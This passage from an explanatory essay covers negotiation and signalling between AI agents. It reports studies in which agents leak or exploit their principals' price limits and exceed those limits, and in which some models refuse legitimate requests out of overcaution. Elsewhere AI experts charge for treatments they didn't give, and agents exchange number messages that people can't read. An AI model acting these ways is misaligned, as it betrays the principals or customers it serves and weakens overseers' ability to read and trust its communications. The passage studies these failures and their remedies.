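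None of the models used the equilibrium without a hint, but doing so would have increased their average loss. The listener was a statistical program that learned from past messages what each one meant, so its estimates were right on average whatever code the speaker used. With a bias of 0.1, a speaker who reveals everything to such a listener loses 0.01 on average, the square of the bias. Using only the words "small" and "large" makes the listener's estimates less precise, which raises the loss to about 0.04. The models therefore did better by being informative, and the experiment doesn't show what they would do if being vague reduced their loss.

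Errors in the scoring program can also distort these tests. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had planned to use a program that read "Interval 7" as the number 7, and so rated GPT-5.5's nearly perfect answers as almost uninformative. They found the mistake by checking the message text directly.

### Giving the limit away

A principal may want its limit kept secret, but it isn't unusual for an agent to reveal it, as the agent in Project Deal did when it announced its principal's whole 100-dollar budget. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 1,435 negotiations each. He counted a leak when an agent gave its principal's limit in a sentence that also presented it as a limit, as in "the lowest we can accept is $425". Offering that amount didn't count. Depending on the model, agents leaked the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. The table shows seven of the models.

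| Model | Stated the limit | Agreed to terms beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33% | 5% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 48% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 74% | 3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 80% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2% | 26% |

Every model except the smallest revealed its principal's limit more often than it violated that limit, so an agent can pass a test of obedience to the limit and still be bad at keeping it secret. Agents stated the limit only about one percentage point more often when the other side probed for it or asked for an unnecessary personal detail than when the other side was cooperative.

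The agents often seem to have used the limit as an argument. In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that she would file a formal complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, which was her limit. She received a $145 credit.

Liu measured the cost of a leak by secretly inserting a sentence that stated the limit into the first message of two of the models. When a negotiation ended in a deal both with and without this sentence, and the model hadn't leaked the limit by itself, the sentence cost the principal about 30% of the surplus that a faithful agent could have won. But Liu's scripted opponent always exploits a stated limit, whereas the informed agents in the split-the-difference experiments knew the limit exactly and still got less than half the surplus. The principal, who doesn't choose the opponent, may therefore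 lose little from a leak to an ordinary language model but a great deal from a leak to a program written to exploit it.

Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning before each answer and didn't test the strongest commercial ones. *MAGPIE* (2025) had earlier tested a commercial model, GPT-4, in negotiations among several agents. GPT-4 leaked 61% of its private information when it had to work out what was sensitive, and still leaked 56% when its instructions listed the secrets and the penalties for revealing them.

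Li and Shi tested 13 more recent models against another language model that pressed them for secrets. On a fresh set of cases, seven of them, including versions of Claude and Gemini, leaked private facts in 18% of conversations and a private bound, such as a minimum price, in 9%. GPT-5 and two others almost never leaked, but they refused legitimate requests in 82% of conversations on the same cases. An agent might, for example, refuse to summarise its own principal's notes. A principal can't use such an agent to tell the other side anything.

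Searching for the figure doesn't catch every leak. A seller's agent that says "she seems pretty motivated" gives away useful information without mentioning a price. Offers can also reveal a limit that the agent never states. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of an agent buying health insurance with a private budget of 3,000 dollars. The agent makes large concessions at first and then smaller and smaller ones, so its offers level off near the budget.

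In the van sale, suppose the buyer's agent closes 40% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It bids 4,000 dollars, then 6,400, then 7,840. The second increase, 1,440, is 60% of the first, 2,400. A seller who guesses that the pattern will continue can add up all the increases still to come and find where the bids are heading:

4,000 + 2,400 / (1 − 0.6) = 10,000.

Three offers have revealed the limit exactly, although a search of the agent's messages would find no leak.

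### Messages that people can't read

All these tests assume that a person, or a program written by one, can tell what a message means. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents exchanged messages of exactly ten numbers, with no agreed meaning, before choosing whether to cooperate. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, either GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3. Their prompts described them as either cooperative or selfish.

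The messages had clear patterns. When agents played once and used ordinary decimal numbers, the five most common numbers made up between 65% and 100% of everything they sent, depending on the model and the game. Many of these numbers came from the game's payoffs. In one game, each player got 3 if both cooperated, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 5. In the most common exchange between GPT-4o agents, the cooperative agent sent a row of 3s and then cooperated, while the selfish agent sent a row of 5s and then defected. That exchange is easy to follow, but the researchers couldn't translate most of the others, particularly those written in hexadecimal (base 16).

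The researchers tested whether the numbers an agent received were related to what it did next, separately for each combination of model, game and pair of personalities. In games played once, they found a significant relationship in 21 of 60 cases, when chance alone would produce about three. When a computer supplied truly random numbers instead, they found no significant relationship in any of 53 cases. But the relationship was about as common, in 23 of 57 cases, when the prompt asked the agents only for random numbers and didn't mention communication, so an agent's numbers can carry information that nobody asked it to send.

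This doesn't prove that the agents understood each other. The second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's, so a link between its message and the first agent's action may partly reflect what the first agent had already planned. The effect on cooperation was also inconsistent across models. When two selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, they cooperated 2% of the time after exchanging messages in English and 53% after exchanging decimal numbers. With selfish GPT-4o agents, only English raised cooperation.

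The experiment shows that reading a transcript doesn't always reveal what an agent disclosed. If the van buyer's agent sent the seller's agent ten numbers along with its bid, the buyer could read them all and still not know whether they revealed his price limit. The experiment isn't evidence that agents invent secret codes by themselves, because the researchers told them to communicate in numbers.

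## Making signals between AI agents credible

When AI agents can write any message for any principal, a negotiator who wants to be believed has to make lying unprofitable or prove that her messages are true. Her method must pass the same test as the haulage firms' audits, which is that the wrong type would lose by copying it and the right type would still gain by using it. Some methods need only a bank account, while others need special hardware or software that hardly exists yet, so it makes sense for her to start with the financial ones.

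### Deposits and guarantees

Suppose a supplier gains $20,000 if buyers believe it is reliable. A reliable supplier fails to deliver 5% of the time and an unreliable one 40%. The supplier can offer a deposit that it forfeits if it fails to deliver. An unreliable supplier expects to lose 40% of the deposit, so it gains nothing by copying the offer if the deposit is at least $50,000. A reliable supplier expects to lose only 5%, so it is willing to offer up to $400,000. Any deposit between $50,000 and $400,000 therefore separates the two types. A $50,000 deposit costs a reliable supplier $2,500 on average.

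A deposit also ties up money. If that costs each supplier 10% of the deposit, the unreliable one loses half its deposit on average, so a deposit of 40 is enough to deter it. But the reliable supplier's cost rises from 2.5 to 6. A guarantee avoids the cost of tying up money because the supplier pays only after a failure. The arithmetic is otherwise the same, but a supplier who expects to be bankrupt by then risks nothing. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that contracts are costly to enforce and never cover everything.

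The customer can cheat too. If the customer keeps the deposit and falsely reports a failure after one good delivery in five, a reliable supplier forfeits 24% of the time and an unreliable one 52%. The smallest deposit that separates them is then about 38, which costs the reliable supplier 9 on average. Sending forfeited deposits to a charity would remove the customer's motive to lie. Software could also decide who gets the money. In the system that *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes, an agent proves that the contract's goal has been met, and a program releases the deposit without anyone's approval. The parties no longer have to trust each other or the agent, but they must still trust the proof checker, the software around it and the tools that supply data about the world, such as a tracker that records when a lorry arrived.

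A deposit can back a claim only if both sides can later observe whether the claim was true. No later event shows that the van buyer would have paid 10,000 dollars, so he can't stake money on the claim that his limit is 6,000.

### Signals in short supply

A haulage firm's agent can write to a hundred customers as easily as to one, so a warm letter no longer shows that the firm wants the contract. Suppose a trading platform gives each firm two free tokens a month to attach to its offers, and a token raises the chance of winning a contract by 10 percentage points. A token is then worth 800 dollars on a contract that would earn the firm 8,000, but only 300 on one that would earn it 3,000. The firm therefore uses its tokens on the two contracts it wants most, and the customers who receive them learn that theirs are those contracts. The signal is credible because using a token on one customer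 means not using it on another. If every firm had a hundred tokens, it would attach one to every offer, and the tokens would no longer show which contracts it wanted most.

Lee and Niederle (2014), in *Propose with a rose?*, tested the idea on an online dating market. They randomly gave participants either two or eight free "virtual roses" to attach to requests for dates. A rose substantially raised the chance that the other person accepted. They ruled out the explanations that roses simply attract attention or that people associate them with a hidden quality in the sender. In an earlier version of the study, Lee, Niederle and colleagues (2011) report that the effect came from recipients who were less desirable than the sender. These recipients may have the most reason to doubt that an offer is serious, much as a small customer might wonder why a large haulier has written.

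The economists' job market uses the same device. Since 2006 the American Economic Association has let each candidate signal interest to two employers. Candidates apply to far more departments than they could visit, and a department with few interview slots doesn't want to waste them on people who would never come.

Participants with more roses also had more of their offers accepted, so negotiators have a reason to get extra signals. A principal who runs ten agents under ten names would have twenty tokens, so the platform would need to check identities. Tokens also can't credibly signal reliability, because an unreliable firm has as many as a reliable one. They show only which deals the sender prefers. This makes them more useful for finding a partner than for haggling, since showing a preference can weaken the sender's position on price, as a round asking price does on eBay.

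### Making an agent's words expensive

If a principal has to pay for its agent's false statements, the statements are no longer cheap talk. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for a false statement by its chatbot. The chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars, the difference between the fare he had paid and the discounted one.

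Although compensation of this kind corrects mistakes, it may not deter lying. Suppose a van seller's agent falsely says that the van has never been in an accident, which adds 2,000 dollars to the price. If the buyer finds out and recovers the 2,000 in 30% of cases, the seller gains 2,000 from the lie and pays back only 600 on average. Damages would have to be about 6,700 dollars to deter the lie. An honest seller would owe no damages, so accepting liability even for that much would be a very cheap signal, provided that courts rarely make mistakes.

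The Canadian ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a principal may be able to disclaim what its agent says. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT warns users that it can be wrong. Defamation differs from a seller's claims about a van, but an agent that opens with a disclaimer may still be turning its claims back into cheap talk, and the other side should discount them. Liability also doesn't usually cover what a party says about its limits. For instance, the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers don't ordinarily treat what a party says it would accept in a settlement as a statement of material fact.

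Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied a stricter form of liability, for results instead of words. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only an expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A cure is worth 10 to the customer, and staying away is worth 1.6. Four experts post prices, and four customers each choose an expert or stay away. Without rules, a selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. The customer is then cured half the time, so a visit is worthwhile only at a price of 3.4 or less. Under liability, the expert has to cure the problem. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the experiment with a newer language model.

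| Customers and experts | Customers who chose an expert, no rules | Customers who chose an expert, liability |
|---|---|---|
| People and people | 66% | 78% |
| People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44–50% | 77–78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both sides | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 on both sides, no stated objective | 0% | 100% |

These results show the largest effect that liability could have, because the rules made it impossible for an expert to leave a problem unsolved. Most of the AI experts still charged for the expensive treatment when they had provided the cheap one.

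Reputation was a less reliable substitute. When Erlei and Meub let GPT-5.1 agents trade for 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and nearly all customers came, but selfish experts kept giving the cheap treatment. With selfish experts, letting customers recognise individual experts lowered the total earned by a group of four customers from 160 to 55, about half of what they would have earned by staying away. When experts had no stated objective, it raised the total from 103 to 184.

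### Showing the instructions

Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In some conditions the agent always maximised the expert's own payoff. In others the expert could choose the agent's objective, and many chose to maximise the combined payoff of expert and customer. With no other rules in force, letting customers see the chosen objectives raised the share who chose an expert from 66% to 80%, and raised the market's income from 52% to 74% of its maximum. The share of customers choosing an expert with a selfish agent fell from 53% to 11%. When every agent was selfish, showing the objective reduced the share of customers who chose an expert from 70% to 56%.

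The experts didn't know that customers might see their choice, so they had no reason to pose as generous. A selfish expert who did know could give its agent the generous objective, but the agent would then give customers with big problems the treatment they needed, and the expert would forgo the 4 that cheating them would have saved. A visible objective protects the customer even if it reveals nothing about the expert's character. But it can cost the principal a lot. In Erlei and Meub's one-off markets, when customers could verify which treatment they received, GPT-5.1 experts with the generous objective charged an average of 3 for the treatment that cost them 6.

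Erlei's customers could trust the disclosure because the experimenter made it. Outside the experiment, a principal could show one set of instructions and run another. The remedy is attestation, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a verifiable claim about an agent that the other side can use without having to trust the issuer. In the design that *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tests in simulation, a monitor compares the agent's model, its tools and a digital fingerprint of its instructions with approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. But the monitor doesn't check the computer the agent runs on, or any agent in another organisation that the first agent later delegates the job to. An agent may also disobey the approved instructions, as when the buyer's agent overspent on an iPhone.

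The proof also has to concern what the parties disagree about. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller who promises to leave the buyer a certain share of the good's value and a buyer who insists on a certain share. Even if both shares are 20%, the deal can fail because each agent applies the figure to its own estimate of the value. In a case worked out from some of Xie's numbers, a good is equally likely to be worth 1,000 or 3,000 dollars to the buyer. The seller's data are right 78% of the time and point to the high value, while the buyer's are right 72% of the time and point to the low one.

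| What the agents have proved | Seller's estimate | Seller's price | Buyer's estimate | Most the buyer's agent will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,560 | 2,048 | 1,560 | 1,248 |
| The seller's data | 2,560 | 2,048 | 2,159 | 1,727 |
| Both sides' data | 2,159 | 1,727 | 2,159 | 1,727 |

Even if the seller proved that it had kept to its 20% rule, the two sides still wouldn't reach a deal. At best, the buyer could then work out the seller's estimate from the price, which leads to the outcome in the second row. They agree only once the seller has also seen the buyer's unfavourable evidence.

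When the buyer suspects the seller of breaking its rule, proof that the seller is following it can help both. In one of Xie's examples, a seller who can't prove restraint remains free to charge a high price, so the buyer protects itself by demanding 25% of the value. With proof, the seller gives up that freedom and the buyer demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before subtracting the cost of the proof. But proof of favourable data may only justify a higher price for a sale that would have happened anyway, so verification can leave buyers worse off, much as Vaccari's work trials could backfire.

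### Bargaining inside a sealed box

Sometimes a seller can't prove the value of what they're selling without giving it away. In the "acquiring a company" problem, the buyer's best offer was zero because any owner could pretend to have a good firm. Showing the buyer evidence of the firm's value would solve this by unravelling, but not if that value lies in a secret recipe the buyer could copy. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose letting AI agents inspect the secret inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read.

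Suppose the owner of a secret recipe knows what it is worth, and the owner and a buyer agree to send agents into protected hardware. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the owner gives its agent the recipe. The owner's agent shows the recipe to the buyer's agent, which judges its value, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the hardware releases the recipe to the buyer and the payment to the owner. If either refuses, the hardware deletes everything. A recipe worth 60 to its owner and 90 to the buyer sells for 75 if the agents split the surplus equally. An owner with a less valuable recipe can't pass it off as a better one by making the same offer, because the buyer's agent examines the recipe.

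*Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure* (Bires, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in which two language models talk freely but report only limited information to their principals. A cryptographic proof that the recipe has a particular property would reveal less, but the buyer might not know which property to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift but ends up with an elephant, because the proof he obtained showed only that the product could lift 10,000 pounds.

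The parties still have to trust the hardware, the program that runs the sale and their own agents' judgement. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that protected hardware shifts trust entirely to its manufacturers. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that a theft requires k of them to collude. If each provider's breach is detected with probability p and a caught provider pays a penalty C, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

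k · C · (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $1 million, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to $1 million. If three providers would have to collude, the limit rises to $21 million. An owner with a more valuable secret should reveal only part of it. The budget limits the damage from an agent's mistakes. If the best invention is worth 1 and the seller takes 60% of the value, the buyer still gains on average when the agent's errors range up to 0.6 with a budget, but only up to 0.4 without one.

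The agents also have to recognise when they are safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to answer an investor's questions about ten inventions, and had another model score how much each one disclosed. None of the ten was actually running in protected hardware.

| What the inventor's agent learned | Average disclosure, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| It had no protection | 0.30 |
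| It had protection | 0.45 |
| It had protection, and a check confirmed this | 0.47 |
| It had protection, but the check failed | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed less after a failed check. After a successful check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed far more, while GPT-4o disclosed far less. On average, telling the agents that they were protected increased disclosure more than confirming it did, so a thief might learn a good deal just by claiming that the protection is in place. It would be safer to have an ordinary program run the check and give the agent the secret only if the check succeeds.

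For the van, a sealed box could take both sides' price limits and release only a price or "no deal". The limits would stay secret, but a buyer who would pay 10,000 dollars could still enter 6,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers this case because its proof uses a broker who receives a private report from each side. Replacing that broker with hardware doesn't by itself relax any of the theorem's assumptions. The box helps in the recipe example because the agents can check what the owner puts in.

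### Revealing only to those who reveal

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, examine what could happen if agents were also able to check each other's types. Each party submits a device, such as a computer program, that reveals the party's type only if the other side's device does the same and both will carry out an agreed plan. If the other side departs from the arrangement, the device withholds the type and punishes them. In the van sale, the plan might be to trade at the midpoint of the two limits whenever the buyer's is higher, and the punishment might be to walk away. A buyer with a limit of 7,000 dollars and a seller with a limit of 5,000, who failed to trade when they submitted sealed offers, would now trade at 6,000. Neither gains by refusing to take part, because refusing means no deal.

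DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can achieve any efficient outcome that leaves each type at least as well off, on average, as under the punishment. Like documents that can't be forged, the devices relax Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumption that the parties can misreport their values, so the plan doesn't have to give anyone a reason to tell the truth. Deposits and liability also relax it, but only for facts that come to light later. Scarce tokens and visible instructions don't relax any of the theorem's assumptions, because it already allows every kind of message and lets the parties commit to any procedure.

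The conditions on disclosure matter because revealing information can be dangerous. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a country could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. A van buyer who proves that his limit is 10,000 has a similar problem if the seller can then ask for all of it. The device avoids this by revealing the limit only to a seller already committed to splitting the surplus.

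Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could wait for ever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs simulate each other but, with a small probability, cooperate without checking, so the simulations eventually stop. If that probability is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this construction assumes the programs can observe each other's randomisation probabilities and that it restricts what they can do. Each side also needs to know that the other is running the code it has read, and that code may contain its owner's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box to read each other's code, but acknowledge that today's AI systems are less transparent than their theory requires.

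Even with better transparency, a seller could verify an agent's type without learning its principal's. A seller who could read every line of the van buyer's agent would learn the limit in its instructions, but a buyer who expected this could write 6,000 there instead of their true limit of 10,000.

Outside evidence can make some types' claims credible. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyses how hard evidence determines which types can imitate which. A haulage firm with a poor delivery record can't produce a good one, so records can prove reliability. Similarly, a buyer with only 6,000 dollars can't show the seller 10,000, so proof of funds can show that a buyer is able to pay a high price. But a haggling buyer wants to prove that it can't pay a high price, and an account holding 6,000 dollars doesn't prove this, because a buyer with 10,000 could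 show the seller an account like that too.
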